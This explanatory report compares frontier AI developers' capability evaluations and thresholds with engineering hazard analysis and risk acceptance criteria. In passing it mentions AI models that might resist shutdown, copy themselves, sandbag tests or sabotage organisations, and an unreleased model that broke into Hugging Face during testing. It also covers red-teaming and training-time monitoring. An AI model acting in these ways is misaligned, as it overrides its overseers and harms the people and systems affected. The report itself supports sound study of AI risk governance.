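# Capability evaluations in place of hazard analysis and risk acceptance criteria for frontier AI

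## What a risk assessment contains and what a capability evaluation measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The companies that build them decide whether to train, release or restrict a model largely through capability evaluations, which test whether it can, for example, answer questions that would stump most biologists or break into a computer network unaided. When a model reaches a level of ability that the company has described beforehand, called a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Some safety engineers, whose field developed around reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, deny that this amounts to a risk assessment. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further and accuse AI laboratories of replacing established safety methods and terms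 with ill-defined substitutes while governments have not settled how much risk from AI is tolerable. Developers answer that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the harms that worry them, and that a model's abilities are the best stand-in they have.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers take much of their fairly settled vocabulary from *Safety aspects* (2014), a short guide for people who write safety standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly, and engineers usually cite it as Guide 51. *Safety aspects* defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment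 face one or more hazards.

When a chemical plant stores compressed gas in a steel vessel, the gas is the hazard, and it is present all day. A rupture of the vessel would be a hazardous event. An operator who walks past on an inspection round is in a hazardous situation, and any harm would be that operator's injury or death.

ISO/IEC defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ...". The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. The guide uses "severity" and "exposure" in their ordinary sense, without formally defining them. A large hazard can therefore carry a small risk. The same gas vessel behind a blast wall in an empty desert is just as hazardous, but hardly anyone is exposed to it.

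The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so nobody can call a product safe in this sense without having a limit in mind. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, in light of society's current values. Engineers call such a limit a risk acceptance criterion when they state it in advance. ISO/IEC advises writers of standards not to use "safe" or "safety" as a descriptive label, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

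ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is ISO's general standard for organisations of every kind. It defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good outcomes and lost sales as well as deaths. It usefully defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in numbers or in words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI practice with both documents. It takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and most of its content from Guide 51, because Guide 51 concerns harm to people.

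AI developers use "threat model" or "threat scenario" for an account of how a severe harm might come about, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) matches these terms with Guide 51's "hazardous event". The match for "dangerous capability" is less clear, and AI developers and safety specialists disagree about whether it is a hazard at all. The definitions do cover misuse. ISO/IEC asks for an assessment of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour.

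### The steps of an assessment

The process in ISO (2018) starts with setting the scope and criteria, continues with risk identification, analysis and evaluation, and ends with risk treatment, which safety engineers usually call risk reduction. The standard is guidance, and ISO notes on its website that companies cannot be certified against it. It sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

An organisation first decides what it is assessing and how much risk it may take. ISO puts these criteria at the start and allows organisations to revise them later. The order matters because people who already know the results can easily set the limit to fit them. Setting criteria also means deciding how to measure likelihood and consequences, over what period, and how to count several risks that occur together. Ziosi and colleagues cite an example from American aviation, where a failure that would prevent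 continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That criterion specifies a severity (the loss of the aircraft), a probability and a unit of exposure.

Risk identification is the search for what could go wrong. Safety engineers call their version hazard analysis and have structured methods for it. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a plant piece by piece and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity that matters. For "more pressure" in a gas vessel, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. ISO says organisations should identify risks whether or not they control the sources.

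Risk analysis then covers how likely the events are, how bad their consequences would be, how well the existing controls work, and how confident the analysts are in their answers. ISO accepts analysis in words, figures or both. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and advises combining several techniques in such cases. A lack of numbers therefore does not by itself disqualify an assessment of AI risk, and critics who imply otherwise are asking for more than the general standard does. But the standard does call for some account of likelihood, even if only a rough one.

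ISO calls the fourth step "risk evaluation", meaning comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria from the first step, while AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. An engineer who reads that a company has evaluated its model may reasonably expect a comparison between an estimated risk and a limit, but will find a test score.

If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it by giving up the activity, removing the source of the risk, or changing the likelihood or the consequences. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, repeats the process. ISO/IEC says designers should first try to make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. This is because even good guards fail or people bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions.

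### A pressure vessel, with numbers

The gas vessel can carry a complete calculation. All the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose that the pressure in the vessel climbs too high 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, that an unprotected vessel would rupture each time, and that a rupture would kill any operator within range. The company has decided in advance to accept such a death at most 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. An operator is within range a tenth of the time. To meet that limit, the vessel can rupture at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years.

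To get from one rupture in ten years to one in 5,000, the plant installs a protective system: a pressure sensor, a small controller and a valve that cuts off the feed. Each overpressure is a "demand" on that system, an occasion on which it has to work. Demands come 0.1 times a year and ruptures may come 0.0002 times a year, so the system may fail on at most

0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002

of its demands, or one in 500. The inverse, 500, is the risk reduction that the system must deliver. Engineers sort such requirements into four bands, the Safety Integrity Levels, each ten times as demanding as the one below. For systems that act only now and then, Level 2 covers a risk reduction of between 100 and 1,000. The vessel needs a Level 2 system.

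This calculation uses each element of risk. The severity is the death of an operator, which doesn't appear as a number but determines how low the limit has to be; a rupture that could kill a hundred people would call for a much lower one. The frequency is 0.1 overpressures a year, and the exposure is one tenth, because somebody is within range a tenth of the time. The limit is 0.00002 deaths a year, which becomes 0.0002 ruptures a year. The derived requirement is a failure rate of 0.002, which corresponds to Level 2. Feakins and colleagues describe the same order: engineers carry out the risk assessment first, take the target level from it, and then work out how to achieve the reduction.

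The requirement follows from the inputs, so anyone who doubts it can trace it back to the input they think is wrong. If the company tightened its limit tenfold, the protective system would have to provide a reduction of 5,000, which is Level 3. If it added a separate relief valve that handled nine in ten overpressures, demand on the protective system would fall to 0.01 a year, the required reduction to 50, and the level to 1. This assumes that the valve and the system do not fail for the same reason.

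The 0.1 is an estimate, though, and would normally be based on plant records or failure data for parts such as the feed valve. If the true figure were 0.3, the required reduction would be 1,500 and a Level 2 system would be inadequate, even though the division was correct. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about Safety Integrity Levels. The method gives a stated reason for the requirement, but that reason may be wrong.

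The engineers would also have tested the steel to find the pressure at which it gives way. They need that figure to define overpressure, but it doesn't show how often the pressure will get that high or who will be nearby when it does.

### The kinds of capability evaluation

Ziosi and colleagues place capability evaluations at the analysis step of the process, and find that AI developers rely on them there more than on any other source of information about a model. The fullest industry account of the methods is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers. It concentrates on a few severe dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that can carry out AI research by themselves. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people who oversee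 it.

Question sets are the cheapest method. A developer asks the model a fixed list of questions and calculates the percentage it answers correctly. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests knowledge that may interest people with malicious aims in biology, chemistry and computer security, and LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biological research. Developers compare the model's score with those of human experts or earlier models. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology than one the developer already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new model is no more dangerous. This comparison takes days and is often sufficient for models well behind the frontier.

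The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges several weaknesses in benchmarks. They often connect only indirectly to real-world risk, and developers seldom check properly whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Benchmarks also leave out obstacles outside the model, such as restricted access to dangerous materials. When the best models all score near 100%, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and someone has to write a harder one.

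In an agent task the model must act, often over many steps and with tools such as a command line. Cybersecurity testers use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, compares the model's solutions to research-engineering problems with those of human experts. The result is a success rate or a score relative to people, and it depends heavily on how hard the testers try to get the best out of the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an evaluation may understate what the model can do because it allows fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than later users will have. For that reason the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvements in technique, or treating a result as valid for a limited time.

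In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. A virologist or a penetration tester, for example, tries to get serious help from the model. Developers often supply a version that has fewer safety restrictions and refuses less, because an attacker may be able to remove the refusals from the public version. The experts can follow up an odd answer or change their approach partway through, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. They then judge how much the model helped and where it failed to help. Their judgement is more detailed than a percentage but harder to compare across models, since another expert might take a different approach.

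Uplift trials come closest to measuring a real-world effect. The testers divide people, typically novices, into two groups and set both the same task, such as a harmless substitute for one stage of work on a pathogen. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference between their success rates is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum describes realistic simulations of this sort as "the most direct measure for risk widely available", but it cautions that a small trial can miss a real effect in the statistical noise. It also cautions that a trial can overstate the risk, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find alone. The trials are also expensive, and the Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model.

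Even a perfect uplift trial doesn't provide enough information to calculate risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, that also requires knowing how many people might attempt the harm, how likely they are to pursue it, and their chance of success under real conditions. The Forum reports that researchers had no agreed method for combining these. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 1% to 2%. If one group makes an attempt every ten years, the model adds 0.001 successful attacks a year. If ten groups each make an attempt every year, it adds 0.1. The trial result would be the same in both cases, but the risk would differ by a factor of a hundred. The trial doesn't measure how often attempts occur, which corresponds to how often demands arrive in the gas vessel example.

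### The outputs beside the vessel

The table sets each method against the four elements that the vessel calculation needed.

| Method | What it yields | Severity | Frequency | Limit | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel calculation (illustrative) | A required level of protection | Death of an operator | 0.1 overpressures a year, with somebody in range a tenth of the time | 0.0002 ruptures a year | Failure on at most 0.002 of demands (Level 2) |
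| Question set | Share of correct answers | None | None | None | None |
| Agent task | Success rate, or score against human experts | None | None | None | None |
| Red-teaming | Experts' judgement of how much the model helped | At most an opinion | None | None | None |
| Uplift trial | Difference in success rate with and without the model | None | In part: the change in success per attempt | None | None |

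The comparison is a little unfair to developers because it puts a whole assessment beside single tests. Ziosi and colleagues make the narrower claim that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", and developers do not use them entirely alone. Before choosing tests, developers work out threat scenarios with specialists in the field. These scenarios normally include a severity, since they are written about serious harms. Some of the entries missing from the comparison therefore appear elsewhere in the company's documents.

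The limit also has an entry of this kind. In their published policies, or frontier safety frameworks, developers specify abilities that they would consider an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Such a threshold plays the same role as the limit of 0.0002 ruptures a year in the vessel calculation, and reaching it triggers requirements much as an excessive rupture rate does. However, the vessel's limit is a number of events per year, while the developer's is a description of what a model can do, and translating one into the other requires a judgement that no test in the table provides.

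## How developers use capability thresholds to decide on training and release

Developers publish rules for turning test results into decisions, and they revise those rules often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) since September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. OpenAI uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November. In early November it was still using the "Critical" rating for a new model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels.

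METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements that the policies share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. A company first has to choose which dangers to watch.

### Choosing the dangers

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm. Tests that closely reflect the potential for that harm must exist or be possible to build. The harm must be severe, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available in, say, 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical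 weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Because a tracked category requires a test, a danger nobody can yet measure cannot become one, however severe it might be, which would surprise a hazard analyst. OpenAI keeps a second list for such dangers, called Research Categories. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It also includes a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, because OpenAI considers its account of that threat too immature. OpenAI still plans responses to some dangers on this list. If a model tends to underperform deliberately on tests, for example, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

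Anthropic sets out four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations that rely on them. None covers cyberattacks. The sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends on how the system is used as well as what it can do. It applies when people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic therefore heads the column listing the thresholds "Capability or usage threshold".

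### Describing the threshold

Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The company gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background.

Anthropic's higher threshold is about new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that later progress by rival models does not make a new model look less dangerous. It revised this threshold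 in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools and no human guidance, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

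These descriptions of ability are fairly careful, although words such as "reasonably hardened" and "many" are open to dispute. They also include some information about the attacker or the target, but not the number of attackers or how often anyone would attempt an attack.

Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. This requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to still greater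 acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. What Anthropic calls effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means roughly an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other inputs.

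Anthropic amended the test in July 2026 to cover a case in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by as much, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The company decided that this case would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is taking four weeks to make an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3. A fivefold acceleration looks like a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI measures the time between model generations against 2024 and Anthropic measures aggregate capability against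 a trend. Both thresholds measure how fast AI is improving rather than an amount of harm.

### Testing, and judging the result

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and the company decides in advance which score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" check the automated results more slowly, through methods such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies by outside parties. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

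The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI bases the finding on both the test results and a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests are.

A developer can also treat a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule this out. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, OpenAI reports having done so even without direct evidence that the models were over the threshold. It applied the same reasoning to its Astra model in August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet that level. This practice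 acts partly as a safety margin, because uncertainty counts against the model. However, "cannot rule out" does not specify a probability, so a company could use it for a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

Anthropic began with stricter testing rules and later dropped them. Its first policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from dangerous capabilities. In an October 2024 changelog entry, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. That month, it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

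That argument has become harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Safeguards and the decision

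Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while developing it and safeguards in place before releasing it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model acting against instructions if the company is going to use it internally on a large scale. At Critical, the safeguards must cover development too. The 2025 text sets no standard for those safeguards and instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified one. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

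Staff set out the protections in a Safeguards Report. They identify how severe harm could arise from the planned release, match each route to harm with safeguards, choose a measure of how well each safeguard works, and set the level it must reach. For misuse, they might measure how much effort red-teamers need to get round the model's refusals, or how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak. This part of the process is the most like the vessel calculation, since a safeguard can fail a test set beforehand, but staff do not derive the required level from a limit on harm.

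The report also includes an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account what rival models already make possible and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the rival's.

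The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk, with or without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Anthropic's rewrite and the Risk Reports

Until 2026, Anthropic tied its capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were numbered sets of safeguards. A model that crossed a threshold needed the corresponding set, and Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from February 2026, ended that arrangement. Anthropic had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It now keeps the level numbers mainly as labels for protections it already has. Under the new version,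 a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a strong argument that the danger is under control.

For the lower chemical and biological threshold, Anthropic describes the developer's argument as a case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. To make that case, a developer would probably need safeguards that are hard for users to bypass and precautions against theft.

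Anthropic treats the conclusions of such arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and no longer promises to follow them if other developers do not. It says this is because a developer who paused while others raced ahead could leave the world less safe. It also lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do. For the lower threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing third level. It promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to match competitors if there is strong evidence that they are all containing the risk well. It may pause in other circumstances but has not committed to doing so.

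Anthropic presents its arguments in Risk Reports, which it undertakes to publish every three to six months. They cover all its publicly released models and certain internal ones, including any that it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. Each report must contain:

- how the company chose the threats and what they are;
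- test results and other evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour;
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are;
- an analysis of the remaining risk from each threat, and an overall assessment;
- an explanation of whether the benefits justify that risk, and why.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide on any release or further development. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important to the overall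 judgement, although the trust can request a review at other times. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their findings are to be public.

A Risk Report is much closer to a risk assessment than a test score is. It covers threats, safeguards and remaining risk together, and Anthropic must say so if it thinks the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. The weakness is that Anthropic has set no level of risk that benefits could not outweigh. ISO puts the criteria at the start of the process, whereas Anthropic weighs risk against benefits at the end. When Anthropic announced the reports in February, it said they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy doesn't require any figures.

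### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

OpenAI has been moving in a similar direction since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The Next Web describes an OpenAI rule that requires programs to monitor the internal activity of models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, during reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. The programs are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The rule therefore still depends on a capability threshold, set by comparison with an existing model.

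In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework for them. By November it had described three stages (research, internal use and external release) and required a safety review before a model could move from one to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and system controls as access widens, so reviewers consider the model's setting as well as its ability.

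### Likelihood, severity, exposure and limits

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, uses the most risk-management language of these documents. In its section on risk acceptance, OpenAI states that it considers the scale and probability of harm. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports estimating severity and probability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

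The document doesn't give the estimates or define the acceptable levels. It has "risk tiers", but Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, in almost the same words as the Critical capability threshold in the other document.

| Threshold | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | No estimate | "Catastrophic", without a figure | Type of user, but not how many | No significant increase in the likelihood of catastrophic harm |
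| Anthropic: automated research | No estimate | Threats to international security, without a figure | None | The same test, extended to state-backed teams, insiders and the AI itself |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: cyber High and Critical | No estimate | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Type of target, but not how many attackers | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
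| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: cyber Tiers 2 and 3 | Estimated by the company, with no figure given | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion lost in one incident | Small organisations at Tier 2, but not how many | "Acceptable levels", undefined |

Developers cover severity best, and OpenAI has two monetary figures for it that differ at least a hundredfold. The lower one includes incidents that the Preparedness Framework would not count as severe. Anthropic comes nearest to limiting likelihood, with an argument that attackers have not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe, but this limits only the increase. Doubling from one attack in a million years is the same relative change as doubling from one in fifty years, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether either would be significant.

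## The safety engineers' case that capability tests are not a risk assessment

Developers attach severities to their capability thresholds but hardly any likelihoods. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually use these thresholds as their risk acceptance criteria anyway, and object that a threshold captures the possibility of harm but leaves out circumstances beyond the model, such as how many attackers there are and what they want. Developers then find it harder to justify a particular safeguard, or decide how strong it needs to be, because they have not tied it to a concrete accident.

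Safety-critical engineers press this objection hardest. Khlaaf set out an early version in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), and Khlaaf and Myers West extended it in 2025. Much of the later paper concerns military AI, but its argument about assurance applies to any use. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, are friendlier to AI researchers and mainly want them to borrow from engineering more faithfully. These works contain five arguments of unequal strength, and some are weaker when applied to a general-purpose model with no single intended use.

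### A score has no operating context

1. How much harm a system does, and how often, depends on who uses it, where and for what.
2. A capability test measures a model apart from any particular user or place.
3. Therefore a test result cannot show how risky the model is.

Khlaaf uses the example of self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. The developers of general-purpose models had specified no such domain. Khlaaf concluded that nobody could tractably evaluate the models' risk, because they had too many applications and each had its own dangers.

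Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aircraft certification, in which a regulator approves a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements. There is no certificate for vehicles in general. They also rely on an old distinction between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its intended job in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. They argue that generic puzzles can't validate a system for critical work because the puzzles don't come from that work.

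Khlaaf's remedy is to assess risk separately for each intended use. She lists seventeen areas of application, from conservation to law. For each relevant one, assessors would consider the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that might suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake.

Risk depends on context, since exposure is part of its standard definition, but specifying that context is much harder. A company that sells general access to a model can't list every use in advance, and its intended uses won't cover someone who wants help misusing a pathogen. Guide 51 partly addresses this by requiring an assessment of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A scenario in which a novice uses a model to make a biological weapon supplies some of the missing context, because it specifies a user, a purpose and an outcome.

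Other critiques are less strict than Khlaaf's from 2023. In a sample safety argument by Feakins and colleagues, the operating context can be as broad as "deployed publicly via an API". Khlaaf and Myers West accept assessing a deployment against a range of risk thresholds as an alternative to assessing specific uses.

A weaker demand therefore still applies to general-purpose models. The developer must specify how people will get access, who they are likely to be and how they might misuse the model, none of which a test score includes. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A critic could go further and say that if nobody can assess a general release, nobody should make one. That position is consistent but needs a further premise about which activities society should permit without an assessment.

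### A score gives neither severity nor likelihood

1. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
2. A capability test estimates neither.
3. Therefore even a perfectly accurate test result is not an estimate of risk.

This argument follows almost directly from the definition of risk, and it holds for any system, with or without a defined use. The Frontier Model Forum concedes most of it by acknowledging that calculating risk also requires the number of people who might attempt an attack.

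Khlaaf illustrates her alternative to a score with a worked example. She adapts a scale from a US military safety standard, on which severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In the example, a system that classifies skin lesions was trained on images that under-represent some groups. A clinic uses it on a patient with darker skin, and it mistakes a cancer for something harmless. She rates this hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. Assessors would then propose a remedy and rate the hazard again.

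A test of the same system would measure its accuracy on a set of images. That accuracy would help an assessor choose the letter B, but the choice would also depend on how many patients with darker skin the clinic sees and whether a doctor checks the result.

Likelihood is the weak point in Khlaaf's method. She left estimating it outside the scope of her paper and called it an open problem for AI. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails because many identical valves wear out more or less at random. Software fails systematically, in that the same flaw under the same conditions produces the same failure, so a wear rate means little. Software engineers therefore use stricter development methods where more is at stake. Khlaaf doubts that this is enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

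The critics therefore ask for a quantity that they don't know how to measure, as developers stress in reply. This difficulty doesn't turn a test score into a risk estimate, but it means the critics can reasonably demand only a rough likelihood, such as "probable" or "remote", that is openly based on judgment. The general standard on risk management accepts likelihoods of this kind.

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a conventional risk assessment would seem to assign it infinite severity. Multiplying that severity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so every such model would be equally unacceptable, and the assessment couldn't show that one safeguard was better than another.

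Feakins and colleagues suggest addressing this problem with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the person responsible to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. However, no finite cost is disproportionate to removing an infinite harm, so the principle helps only if the assessors first agree to treat catastrophe as very bad but finite.

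### Without a limit there is nothing to pass

1. A risk assessment ends by comparing the estimated risk with a limit that somebody set beforehand.
2. Nobody has set such a limit for frontier AI.
3. Therefore a frontier model can neither pass nor fail a risk assessment.

Khlaaf and Myers West think that work on AI safety has largely skipped the question "How safe is safe enough?" Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's 2023 paper, made a similar point to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency. The agency had asked whether accountability practices could have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Trail of Bits replied that they could, but only by assessing claims that developers had already specified and could be held to. An auditor could then check whether a company kept its promise,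 but would have no basis for finding the promise too weak.

The argument is a little too strong, because the developers' thresholds do, in one sense, give a model something to pass. The problem arises afterwards, when the company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient.

Ziosi and colleagues raise further practical problems. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add more safeguards at each threshold, so outsiders can't easily compare their decisions. Developers also often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin should allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and users who get round the safeguards.

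The third problem is that developers mostly judge each danger separately. Suppose a model falls just short of the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Each result is acceptable under the company's rules, but the rules often don't specify how to combine them. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

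None of this requires a model to have a defined use. A public authority could in principle limit the expected deaths per year from all uses of a model. But Khlaaf acknowledged in 2023 that tolerable risk is hard to determine for AI systems, because they fail in new ways that nobody can quantify as engineers quantify the failures of control equipment. She and Myers West expect that setting socially acceptable limits will take years or decades, and developers release new models every few months. The argument is right about what is missing, but it gives a company no limit to apply to its next model.

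### A safety case cannot supply its own limit

1. A safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence, shows that a system meets a claim, and the claim comes from a limit on risk.
2. Some developers take their target from the safety case.
3. Therefore their safety case shows only that the system meets a standard that the case itself supplied.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to a phrase Google DeepMind had published by April 2025, "a robustness target set based on a safety case", where robustness means how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. They argue that in established practice, a risk analysis produces the limit a system must stay within, and the safety case then shows that it does. Reversing the order also blurs the line between the people who decide how much risk is tolerable and the technical staff who measure it.

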